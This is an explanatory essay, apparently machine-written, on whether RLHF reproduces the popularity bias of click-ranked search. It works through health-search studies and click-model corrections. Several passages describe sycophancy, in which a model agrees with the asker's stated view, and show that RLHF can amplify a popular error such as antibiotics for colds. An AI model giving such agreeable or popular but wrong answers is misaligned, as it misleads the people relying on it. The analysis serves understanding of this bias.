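# Does learning from human approval reproduce the popularity bias of engagement-ranked search?

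## Two systems that learn from what people choose

A web search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages. An AI chatbot answers questions with a language model, a program that builds text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. Companies improve both partly by using human choices. Search companies log which results people click and use the logs to help rank pages. AI developers show people alternative answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the language model to produce answers like the ones people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

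People often choose what is true, but not always. Antibiotics don't cure colds, because viruses cause colds, but many people believe they do. Someone with that belief may well click a page that recommends antibiotics, or give a higher rating to an answer that does. Popularity bias is the advantage an item gains when many people have seen it, believe it or find it familiar, regardless of whether it is correct. A search engine that ranks pages by engagement (clicks, reading time and other traces of use) is an obvious place to look for this bias. It is less obvious whether RLHF brings the same bias into language models. Health questions make a good test because physicians and medical reviews can supply the right answers.

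### Clicks and comparisons

In outline the two systems run in parallel, though the people in them do rather different jobs.

| | Search engine | Language model with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a query | a prompt |
| What people see | a ranked list of links with short abstracts | usually two complete answers |
| What they do | click some links, skip others | pick the better answer |
| Who they are | the person searching | often a paid rater |
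| What the choices train | a ranking function | a reward model, which then guides the training of the language model |
| What changes | the order of existing pages | how probable each possible answer is |

Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) showed how to learn a ranking from clicks. Each search leaves a record of the query, the ranking shown and the links the user clicked. Joachims had evidence against counting every click as a vote for a page's relevance. In logs of about 1,400 queries to LASER, a search engine for the computer science pages at Carnegie Mellon University, the average rank of the clicked links was almost the same for three ranking methods, although people who judged the results directly found that the methods differed substantially in quality. Users scan roughly the first ten links and click the most promising ones, even if all of them are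 poor.

Joachims used clicks only to compare links with one another. Suppose a user clicks the links at ranks 1, 3 and 7. Somebody who reads from the top must have passed over link 2 before clicking link 3, which suggests that link 3 suits the query better than link 2. By the same reasoning, link 7 probably suits it better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. A learning algorithm then weights features of the pages, such as how many words a page's title shares with the query, so that the resulting ranking contradicts as few of these comparisons as possible. After a couple of hundred training examples, the method gave one group of users better results than Google did.

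Much of what the public knows about how Google ranks results comes from an antitrust ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). Google records which links people click, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they return from a page. Its Navboost system, in effect a giant table of queries and the clicks that followed them, uses 13 months of data, as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in more than 17 years. RankEmbed, another of Google's ranking models, combines search logs with scores from human raters, so it would be wrong to sharply contrast search with chatbots by saying that only chatbots learn from raters.

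The court also found that Google does not use click data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its Gemini language models. Google had considered it and decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. Google does use unspecified "Search data" to tune the model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries on its results pages. If chatbots share a bias with search, it is much more likely to come from the text they train on and the way people rate their answers than from search clicks passing directly into the model.

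Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for language models. Developers start with a model already trained on a large amount of web text and tune it on example questions and answers until it responds reliably. Raters then compare pairs of its answers. A reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. Because the reward model scores the last-stage answers in place of raters, any mistakes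 it learned from the raters' comparisons also affect the policy's training.

Lambert warns that the answer raters prefer is often not correct, which closely resembles what Joachims found about clicks. The preferred answer is clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative on the screen, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. But a rater can read both answers in full before choosing, while a searcher clicks after seeing only a title and an abstract. Ratings should therefore be better evidence of quality than clicks, at least where the rater knows enough to spot the error.

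### What the reward model's score means

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

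Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives A an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average penalty $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across comparisons.

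Now suppose that many raters see the same two answers and that a share $p$ of them picks A. Write $d$ for the score gap $r_A - r_B$. The average penalty is

$$L(d) = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the penalty is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 60% of raters pick A, the gap is 0.41. At 75% it is 1.10 and at 90% it is 2.20.

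The formula has no term for truth. If A is a common mistake, B is correct and 60% of raters pick A, then a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores A 0.41 higher than B. Hiring more raters of the same kind only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

When there are many possible answers, an error can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than the correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, whether one group of answers scores higher on average than another depends on the average log-odds of winning over all cross-group pairs. Lopsided comparisons therefore count heavily. For example, suppose an error wins 60% of the time against nine equally common correct answers but loses 99% of the time to a tenth, exceptionally clear one. Most comparisons favour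 the error, but its average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about $-0.09$, so the correct answers score higher on average. A few very good corrections can outweigh a lot of mild bias, provided that raters see them.

### What training does with the score

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would soon find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base model, the version from which this stage of training starts. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the objective is

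$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Take an answer that the policy writes, work out how many times more probable it is now than under the base model, take the logarithm, and average over all the policy's answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the policy often writes things that the base model would hardly ever have written. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

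This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. To prove it, we divide the objective by $\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm, which leaves, apart from a constant, minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution.

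Putting the score gap from the ratings into the solution shows how the pieces fit together. For two answers,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives the popular mistake A 20% of the time and the correct answer B 80% of the time, and that 60% of raters prefer A. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises the share of mistaken answers to 27%. Stronger optimisation, with $\beta = 0.1$, raises it to 94%. But if only 40% of raters prefer A, training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces its share to below 1%. Training therefore makes the mistake more common when more than half of raters prefer it, and less common when fewer than half do. As Shapira and colleagues put it, optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it. The example is idealised, because real reward models learn from limited data and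 real training algorithms only approximate the exact solution.

Search has no direct counterpart to $\beta$. In Joachims's system the engine sorts pages by score, so a page with a higher score ranks higher, however small the difference. How much a page gains from ranking higher depends on how much more attention people give to the top of the list.

### Three ways to be popular

An item or answer can be popular because many people have seen it, because many people believe it, or because it sounds familiar. Exposure bias occurs when a page near the top of the results collects clicks partly because of its position, and those clicks help keep it there. Belief bias is the tendency to choose an answer because it fits what one already thinks, or what most people think. Typicality bias is raters' tendency to favour predictable wording, even when two answers are equally correct.

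Exposure, existing beliefs and familiar wording could all favor bad advice about antibiotics in search results. Exposure bias depends on a long list in which some items get far more attention than others, whereas a rater comparing two answers can read both. Beliefs and familiar wording can sway a rater as easily as a searcher. RLHF might therefore reproduce the biases that come from belief and wording but not the one that comes from exposure.

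Sycophancy differs from popularity bias because a sycophantic answer agrees with the view the asker has expressed, even when that view is wrong or unpopular. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the view the asker expresses. If one person writes "I think antibiotics will cure my cold" and another writes "I think antibiotics never cure anything", a sycophantic model agrees with both, while a model biased towards the popular belief gives both the same answer. Shapira and colleagues define the bias behind sycophancy as a preference for whatever stance the prompt contains, which can favour opposite sides of one issue in different conversations.

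A preference for agreement and belief bias can both raise the rating of the same answer. A rater may reward agreement because it seems kind or supportive, without sharing the asker's belief. Or the rater may share the asker's misconception and mistake the agreeable answer for the true one, which is belief bias. An experiment in which the asker always voices the common misconception cannot separate the two.

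### Four links to test

For RLHF or click-based ranking to entrench a popular error, four things have to happen.

1. People's choices depart from the truth, so that they pick the popular error over the correct answer often enough to matter.
2. The model that learns from those choices inherits the departure. A reward model scores the error higher, or a ranking function does, even after any statistical correction for a result's position on the page.
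3. Optimisation enlarges it, so that the error appears more often, or higher up, than it did before training.
4. A loop sustains it, because what people see as a result shapes the next round of choices.

Each link can fail separately, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For instance, raters might prefer an error by a margin too small for the reward model to learn, or a developer might correct the error before the next round of data collection.

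There is also some doubt about what the ratings measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who rate AI answers often have no settled preference and make one up on the spot, as survey researchers have long found with political opinions. In their experiments on two datasets of human ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. Their argument mainly concerns value-laden judgements, and they accept that ratings are more reliable where one answer is clearly better. A medical question with a known answer belongs in that more reliable group only if the rater can tell which answer is right, and a rater who can't still has to pick one.

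A popular error in the output may also have a cause other than human choices. Poor health pages may appear at the top of a results list because the pages available on the web are poor, and an engine that ignored clicks could rank them just as high. A chatbot's errors may likewise come from other parts of its training. According to Lambert, developers in 2026 train language models on several signals besides human approval, including example answers, judgements by other AI models and automatic checks of correctness.

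## How accurate health search was, and which answers people clicked

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), Ryen White of Microsoft compared two physicians' answers to yes-no medical questions with the results from Bing, the company's search engine. The physicians answered 1,000 questions from Bing's logs and agreed on 674, answering yes to 55.2% of those. Of the pages in the search results, 35.0% contained only a yes answer, 12.7% contained only a no answer, and the rest contained both or neither.

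Of the pages that gave a yes or no answer, almost three in four gave yes, although the doctors answered yes to little more than half of the questions. This imbalance matters more because White found almost the same mix of pages whichever answer was right.

White found that the top search result gave the right answer 45.0% of the time. The searcher's last satisfied click, meaning the last click followed by a stay long enough to suggest that the page was useful, led to the right answer 52.3% of the time. The top result was right 57.1% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 22.9% of the time when it was no.

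Answering yes to all 674 questions would score 55.2%, which seems to beat both the engine and its users. The comparison isn't quite fair, because White's overall figure of 45.0% for the top result can't be a plain average over those questions. The top result was right 57.1% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 22.9% when it was no, and weighting these by the doctors' answers gives 41.8%. The overall figure would be 45.0% only if yes was correct in about 65% of cases, perhaps because some questions counted more than once. Answering yes every time would score about 65% on those cases, so the top result did even worse by comparison than the 55.2% suggests.

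On the other hand, some top results were probably counted as wrong because they gave no single answer. If every top result answered yes or no, and the answers were unrelated to the truth, accuracy on yes questions and accuracy on no questions would add up to 100%. They add up to 80%, which suggests that about a fifth of top results gave no single answer. Excluding those raises the top result's accuracy to roughly 56%, still below 65%.

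The last satisfied click was right about seven percentage points more often than the top result. Searchers preferred yes answers, and most of the right answers were yes, so this preference would have raised their accuracy even if they couldn't tell good pages from bad ones.

### What drew the clicks

Searchers clicked yes results more readily than no results. People click results near the top of a page regardless of content, so White also compared clicks for the top position alone, and searchers still favoured yes. White then counted how often searchers skipped one result to click another further down. They skipped a no result to click a yes result in 42% of cases, and a yes result to click a no result in 9%. Yes pages outnumbered no pages by less than three to one, so their greater number can't fully explain a gap of almost five to one.

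Joachims's method learns from this kind of skip, which it counts in favour of the clicked link. Taken at face value, White's figures would give such a system about 82 comparisons favouring yes for every 18 favouring no. The system would also need a feature that distinguishes yes pages from no pages, such as typical words or each page's past clicks. It could then easily learn to rank yes pages higher, even when the correct answer is no.

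Horvitz, Awadallah and White (2016) say in a Microsoft patent application, *Compensating for Bias in Search Results*, that people are more likely to click results that appear near the top, state a link between a symptom and a disease, or mention something alarming, such as a heart attack or a stroke. They propose, among other remedies, showing searchers how likely a disease is given their symptoms.

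People don't always believe the alarming results they click. Someone with a headache may click a page about brain tumours to rule one out. If the search engine counts that click in the page's favour, the page benefits from being frightening, even if nobody who clicked thought they had a tumour. A person asked to pick the better of two AI answers has less reason to choose one out of worry, although they may still prefer the more cautious answer.

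Existing beliefs also mattered, as people who had already made up their minds were hard to persuade. In a later experiment, White asked people what they believed, then showed them results with every page for one answer ranked above every page against it. *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) reports that 74.9% of White's participants answered correctly when the right answer was yes. When the right answer was no, accuracy reached 63.1% at best, even with all the no pages at the top. White and Eric Horvitz also found that people with firm beliefs about whether treatments work were hard to persuade, using both real search results and an even mix of pages for and against.

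### Whether clicks caused the skew

An engine that learns from people who prefer yes answers will tend to rank pages with those answers first. White suggested that this might explain Bing's skew, but did not test it. White named three other possible causes: people phrase their queries positively, search engines match the words in those queries, and web pages mostly contain yes answers.

The first two causes work together. As Horvitz and colleagues point out, people tend to ask "Can acid reflux cause back pain?" and seldom ask whether the two are unrelated. A page claiming that acid reflux causes back pain will contain most of the words in the first question. There may be no page saying that it doesn't, since hardly anyone writes about what acid reflux doesn't cause. An engine that only matched words could therefore return mostly pages that answer yes, even without any click data.

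Horvitz and colleagues say that pages using formal terms such as "treat" tend to be more accurate than pages using everyday ones such as "help". Asking whether a herb *helps* with a cold may therefore bring up less accurate pages than asking whether it *treats* one.

However, a small experiment suggests that people may leave their doubts out of a query, even when someone else has suggested those doubts to them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search*, Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021) told some participants that a friend's grandfather had dementia and was considering melatonin, but had heard that it didn't work, and asked them to help confirm this. They typed neutral queries such as "melatonin and dementia", and people given negative stories like this one did neither better nor worse than the others.

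White and Hassan's *Content Bias in Online Health Search* (2014) investigates the causes most directly. They studied questions about whether medical treatments work, and took the right answers from reviews by Cochrane, a charity whose researchers gather a treatment's clinical trials and judge what they show together. They analysed a popular search engine's logs, examined results far down its lists, and paid people to judge both the captions (the title and abstract shown for each result) and the pages they linked to.

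White and Hassan found significant bias in the pages the engine had indexed, before any ranking took place. They also found that certain ranking signals and query terms favoured biased results. They say the results amplify biases that searchers already show in their search activity. We would expect this if clicks had trained the engine to favour good news, but also if searchers and the people who write web pages were optimistic about the same treatments. In their summary of the findings, White and Hassan don't estimate how much clicks contributed.

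Medical papers are a useful comparison with web pages because many people who write web pages, such as sellers of remedies and hopeful patients, don't write papers. Hashavit and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on treatments, most of them from White and Hassan's list. People with a life-science education read the abstracts and judged whether each paper supported the treatment. Three physicians had separately used the Cochrane reviews to decide which treatments worked.

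| | Effective | Inconclusive | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten web results, White and Hassan | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| PubMed papers, Hashavit and colleagues | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Treatments according to Cochrane reviews, Hashavit and colleagues | 48% | 36% | 16% |

The rows don't all cover the same questions, so small differences between them mean little. The last row describes 234 treatments, while the PubMed row describes 1,778 papers on 170 of them. Only 41% of those 170 treatments were effective, so the papers' conclusions look even more optimistic when compared with those treatments alone.

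For 24 treatments, none of the retrieved papers agreed with the physicians' verdict, and Hashavit and colleagues left these out of the 170. They included 8 of the 38 ineffective treatments but only 2 of the 112 effective ones. So for about a fifth of the treatments that didn't work, a reader could have read every retrieved paper without finding that conclusion in any of them.

PubMed is an imperfect control, because the researchers used its "Best Match" order and took at most 20 papers for each treatment, so the ranking could have favoured positive papers. But after they removed the irrelevant papers, an average of only about ten per treatment remained. This suggests that the search had often run out of relevant papers and that the ranking had little effect on which ones were included, so most of the optimism probably came from the papers themselves.

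Pogacar and colleagues found the same shortage on the open web. They used Bing, Yahoo and Google to collect pages about ten treatments for their own experiment. For some treatments, they struggled to find eight pages saying that the treatment didn't work, and had to use pages about its side effects or possible harms. If researchers looking for negative pages struggle to find eight, an ordinary searcher will see few of them however the results are ranked.

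White's accuracy figures suggest that yes answers outnumbered no answers by about 2.5 to 1 in the top position, compared with 2.8 to 1 across all the results. If clicks had been pushing yes pages upwards, the ratio should have been higher in the top position. This is only weak evidence that clicks weren't having that effect, partly because the two ratios may rest on different sets of questions, and partly because Bing may have used clicks to choose which pages reached the first page of results.

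A search engine's engineers could measure the effect of clicks by ranking the same pages for the same queries with and without click data, then counting the wrong answers near the top each time. No such comparison seems to be public. On the available evidence, a skewed supply of pages explains much of the skew in the results, and clicks may have added an unknown amount. This is a weaker claim than the familiar one that searchers push errors to the top by clicking on them. White showed that searchers' choices leaned toward wrong answers, but nobody in this line of work showed how much those choices changed the ranking.

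### What people concluded from the results

The skew matters most if people believe what they find, whatever caused it. Hashavit and colleagues had 117 people research 40 treatments for an imaginary friend, using any search engine they liked. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and lost a small amount for each wrong one. Excluding a few "don't know" answers, they were right 47% of the time, overestimated the treatment 34% and underestimated it 19%.

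Participants were right about 61% of the effective treatments but only 35% of the ineffective ones. There were about as many chances to underestimate a treatment as to overestimate one, so the mix of questions doesn't explain the optimism. Participants also didn't rely mostly on dubious websites. PubMed supplied 31% of the answers, more than any other site, and those answers were the least accurate and the most likely to be too optimistic. People with a university degree did only slightly better than the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

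This study can't separate the effects of bad results from those of bad reading, because participants chose their own pages. Pogacar and colleagues controlled which results participants saw. Sixty students judged whether ten treatments were helpful, unhelpful or of uncertain value. Five of the treatments worked and five didn't. Each student judged two treatments without help. For each of the other eight, the student saw a realistic page of ten search results, with either eight correct and two wrong or the reverse. The first correct result was at rank 1 or rank 3.

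With no search results, participants were right 43% of the time. Mostly correct results raised this to 65%, and mostly wrong results cut it to 23%, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. "Uncertain" was never the right answer, so some of these errors came from people being careful. But the share of answers that were the opposite of the truth also rose, from 20% without results to between 35% and 41% with mostly wrong ones.

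The averages hide a large difference between treatments that work and treatments that don't. Averaging Pogacar and colleagues' figures separately for the two groups gives the following accuracy:

| | No results | Mostly wrong results | Mostly correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that work | 48% | 37% | 73% |
| Treatments that don't work | 38% | 10% | 56% |

Real search engines mostly err by praising treatments that don't work, so the 10% figure is the worrying one. Wrongly negative pages about a useful treatment misled participants much less. The most striking case was cinnamon as a remedy for diabetes. Half of the participants who saw no results correctly said that it didn't help, but none of those who saw mostly wrong results did.

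In one case the popular error was to doubt a treatment that works. Caffeine helps with asthma, but only one of the 12 participants who answered without search results said so. Even mostly wrong results raised accuracy to 25%, and mostly correct ones raised it to 79%. An engine that favours good news would correct this error, so a preference for yes is not the same as popularity bias, although the two coincide whenever many people believe in a useless treatment. White's click figures are evidence of a preference for yes, and they bear on popular errors only where the popular belief is also the hopeful one.

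The number of wrong pages had a clearer effect than their position. When most results were correct, participants were right 70% of the time if a correct page came first and 59% of the time if two wrong pages came above it. However, the effect of rank on accuracy was not statistically significant. When most results were wrong, putting a correct page first made no difference to accuracy. Knowing about the treatment helped a little. When most results were wrong, participants who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

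These results look different from the earlier finding that beliefs are hard to change. One likely reason is that White and Horvitz asked people what they believed before they searched, so anyone who then changed their mind would have had to admit to the experimenter that they had been wrong. Pogacar and colleagues chose not to ask, and compared the accuracy of whole groups instead. The search results they showed people were also severely skewed, though no more than those White and Hassan had measured in a real search engine.

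The students may have been careless, or may have repeated the most common answer to please the researchers. To find out, Ghenai, Smucker and Clarke (2020), in *A Think-Aloud Study to Understand Factors Affecting Online Health Search*, repeated the task with 16 students who thought aloud while a researcher took notes. These students spent about ten minutes on each question, compared with four in the earlier study, but their accuracy hardly improved. They were right 67% of the time with mostly correct results and 32% of the time with mostly wrong ones.

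Their comments help to explain why. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned what most of the results said, and 13 mentioned whether a source seemed trustworthy. Five mentioned their prior beliefs, and only two mentioned the order of the results. Nobody mentioned wanting a treatment to work, although their answers again leaned towards "helpful". People can't report influences they don't notice, so rank and optimism may still have affected their answers.

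Checking the sources offered limited protection. One participant trusted a doubtful website because other sites agreed with it. Others spoke of each page as if it were a person with an opinion, and assumed that the majority view in the results was the majority view in the world. Counting pages is reasonable only if they are a fair sample of what informed people think, and even medical papers are not. When Hashavit and colleagues classified treatments by a simple majority of PubMed papers, this method labelled 14 of 30 ineffective treatments as effective. If the engine has also used earlier searchers' clicks to choose the pages, part of the agreement a searcher sees reflects only those earlier searchers' preference for "yes" answers.

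## What a click measures and what click models can correct

White's searchers preferred yes results even among clicks on the top position, so position alone can't explain their preference. But position does affect clicks, and a company that learns from clicks has to correct for those a page gets only because it is near the top. The company usually does this with a click model, which statistically separates the reasons for a click. If such a model could also remove the effect of popular beliefs, click-trained ranking would be much less likely to promote popular errors.

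### Where people look

The position-based model is one of the oldest click models and still one of the most used. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, write the probability of a click on page $d$ at rank $k$ for query $q$ as

$$P(\text{click} \mid q, d, k) = \theta_k \, \zeta_{q,d}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that a user examines rank $k$, and $\zeta_{q,d}$ is the page's attractiveness, the probability that a user who looks at the result clicks it. The model assumes that rank affects whether users look at a result, but not whether they click it once they have looked. Researchers also call attractiveness "relevance" or "preference". The choice of word matters for health pages, because a page about antibiotics for colds can be relevant to a searcher's question and attractive to that searcher even if it is wrong.

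Eye tracking supports the first half of the model. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of 29 Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often and at the later ones less and less. Attention dropped again after the fifth or sixth result, where most students had to scroll. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, placed the result people needed at different ranks on the first page. When it was ranked low, people searched longer and found it less often, especially if they wanted information rather than a particular website.

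The drop in attention also depends on the query. Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, note that someone who types "cnn" wants one site and expects it at the top, while someone who types "voice recognition" may look through several. They estimated separate examination probabilities for each query from a commercial search engine's logs, and their model predicted click rates better than one that used the same probabilities for every query. Most health questions resemble the second query. A correction based on average behaviour would probably underestimate how often people with health questions look at lower results, and would therefore give clicks on those results too much weight.

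Click logs provide only the product of $\theta$ and $\zeta$. Researchers can separate the two if the same page has appeared at different ranks. For example, if people click a page in 30% of searches when it is first and in 12% when it is second, the model implies that they examine rank 2 40% as often as rank 1. Search companies can create such comparisons by shuffling the results for a small share of live searches, an approach that Wang, Golbandi and colleagues describe in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. But shuffling gives some users worse results, so companies have a reason to do it sparingly.

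### Clicking a result because it comes first

Although the Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often, they clicked the first far more. The first result might have been better. To find out, Joachims and colleagues ran a second round, which produced usable eye recordings from 16 students. They secretly swapped Google's top two results for some students and reversed the order of the whole page for others. Separate judges compared the abstracts without knowing their original order. The table combines the normal and swapped pages and counts the cases in which a student clicked just one of the top two links.

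| Abstract the judges preferred | Clicked only the first link | Clicked only the second link |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |

When the judges saw no difference between the first two links, the first got 20 of the 24 clicks. Even when they preferred the second link, the first got 15 of 24. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people trust the search engine to put the best result first.

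Trust may be only part of the explanation, because the students usually read from the top and could stop early. In the first round, they had looked at the second abstract before only 57% of their clicks on the first link. For the other 43%, they may have been content with the first result they read. Removing 43% of the 20 first-link clicks in the last row still leaves about 11, against 4 for the second link, but with so few clicks the size of the trust effect is very uncertain.

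Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski found a weaker effect in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. In 2016 they repeated an experiment that used the same three orderings, from *In Google we trust* by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, who included most of the Cornell team. Google's top result attracted about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Among the 25 German students, position influenced where they looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. However, the students rated relevance themselves after finishing each task, and may have given high ratings to the results they had already clicked. Many were also studying library and information science, so they probably knew more about search than most people.

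A result can also get clicks because the results around it are poor, which the position-based model doesn't allow for. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the page and put the worst results on top, students clicked less often, but the results they did click near the top were worse than the ones other students clicked there. If almost every available page praises a useless treatment, people will click some of those pages, and their clicks could partly reflect the lack of anything better.

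Ranking a page higher gets it more clicks, but it may not make people believe the page more. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman tested this in three online experiments with 3,196 people (*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, 2023). Each participant saw ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order. They clicked one result, then rated how trustworthy one or more results seemed. Each step down the page cut the odds of a click by about 16%, so an accurate result at rank 10 had about a fifth of the odds of one at rank 1. But the trustworthiness ratings did not vary with rank, whether or not the participant had clicked the result.

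People therefore seem to trust the search engine to find relevant pages without taking a high rank as evidence that a page is true. Pogacar and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of rank on people's answers about treatments. Exposure bias can increase a page's clicks without making its readers more likely to believe it.

In the same experiments, only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked it. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues had chosen blatant falsehoods, such as "Covid is a hoax", and tested them beforehand to make sure people recognised them as false. In the first experiment, 85% of participants supported vaccination, so its false claims about vaccines were unpopular with them. We can therefore infer little from the low click rate about how often people would click an error that many believe, such as the idea that antibiotics cure colds.

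### Captions and familiar websites

Before they click, searchers see only a page's caption and the name of its website. Gollapudi and Panigrahy therefore warn that clicks measure the quality of the caption more than the quality of the page, and recommend combining clicks with other evidence, such as how long people stay on the page.

For simple factual questions, the abstract seems to be a fair guide to the page. Joachims and colleagues inferred preferences from clicks and skips, and these matched 83% of judgements based on the abstracts and 78% of judgements based on the full pages, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was also weak evidence that readers recover from misleading abstracts. When a student clicked one link and later another, judges who had read the pages preferred the later one 64% of the time, compared with 47% for judges who had seen only the abstracts,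 but that difference wasn't significant either.

Their questions included the location of New York's tallest mountain, and someone who opens the wrong page will soon notice that the answer isn't there. But a page that recommends a useless remedy does contain an answer, and a reader who already believes in the remedy has no reason to click another result. Reading time won't necessarily reveal the mistake either. In White's data, even the last satisfied click led to the right answer only about half the time.

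A website's name can also lead people to trust a page before they read it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attached the accurate abstracts to established medical websites in their first experiment and to obscure ones in their second. The average trust rating was 3.41 out of 5 with the established sites and 2.81 with the obscure ones. They didn't test this difference statistically, because the two experiments used different people. The wording of the question also differed. Their third experiment gives firmer evidence, because they assigned warnings at random. A banner saying that the sources' reputations were unknown lowered trust in accurate results by 0.23 points but did not significantly change the already low trust in false ones.

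Clicks on the web are concentrated on a small number of sites. Schultheiß and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of Yahoo queries in which about 10,000 websites received roughly 80% of the clicks on results pages. Familiarity may be one reason, but those sites may also have ranked higher or been better. Relying on a site's reputation is often sensible but can mislead, as it may have when Hashavit and colleagues' participants got their least accurate answers from PubMed.

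When a page changes rank, its caption and its website's name move with it. An appealing title is just as appealing at rank 8 as at rank 1, so the position-based model includes its effect in the page's attractiveness. Shuffling the results shows how much rank affects clicks, but not how much of the remaining appeal comes from the title, the site or the quality of the page.

### Correcting for position

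The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring. "Propensity" here means the probability that a user examines the result, and the method divides each click by that probability. If the engine has shown a page $N$ times, the estimate of its attractiveness is

$$\hat{\zeta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{C_i}{\theta_{k_i}}$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the user clicked on occasion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is the page's rank on that occasion. A click at a rank that only 40% of people examine counts as 2.5 clicks, to make up for the people who never looked. Under the position-based model, the average value of each term is $\theta_k \zeta / \theta_k = \zeta$, so the estimate is right on average.

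Suppose the first result of a search about colds wrongly recommends antibiotics and the second is correct. Everyone examines the first result and 40% examine the second. The correct page is slightly more attractive, at 0.35 against 0.30.

| | Examination probability | Attractiveness | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page, rank 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 300 | 300 |
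| Correct page, rank 2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 140 | 350 |

Raw clicks favour the wrong page by more than two to one. Dividing each page's clicks by the probability that users examined it puts the correct page ahead, revealing a preference for the better page that exposure bias had hidden.

The result depends on having the right examination probabilities. If the correct page had appeared only at rank 2, its 140 clicks would fit an examination probability of 0.4 and an attractiveness of 0.35 just as well as 0.7 and 0.20. With the second pair, the wrong page would stay on top. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis warn that many combinations of values can usually explain the same clicks equally well, while existing methods give a single value with no indication of how certain it is. Their model estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity.

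Inverse propensity scoring is also unstable for results at rarely examined ranks. If only 1% of people examine a result, the method counts each click on it as 100, so a few accidental clicks can greatly change its score. Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, describes this instability as an obstacle to using the method in practice. Oosterhuis's alternative starts with a prediction of what users prefer and uses the clicks to correct it. On benchmark datasets, it needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what inverse propensity scoring achieved with a billion. Most questions about particular treatments could never attract a billion searches, so an engine ranking results for them has to rely heavily on what it has learned from other queries and pages.

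### Why trust bias needs a different correction

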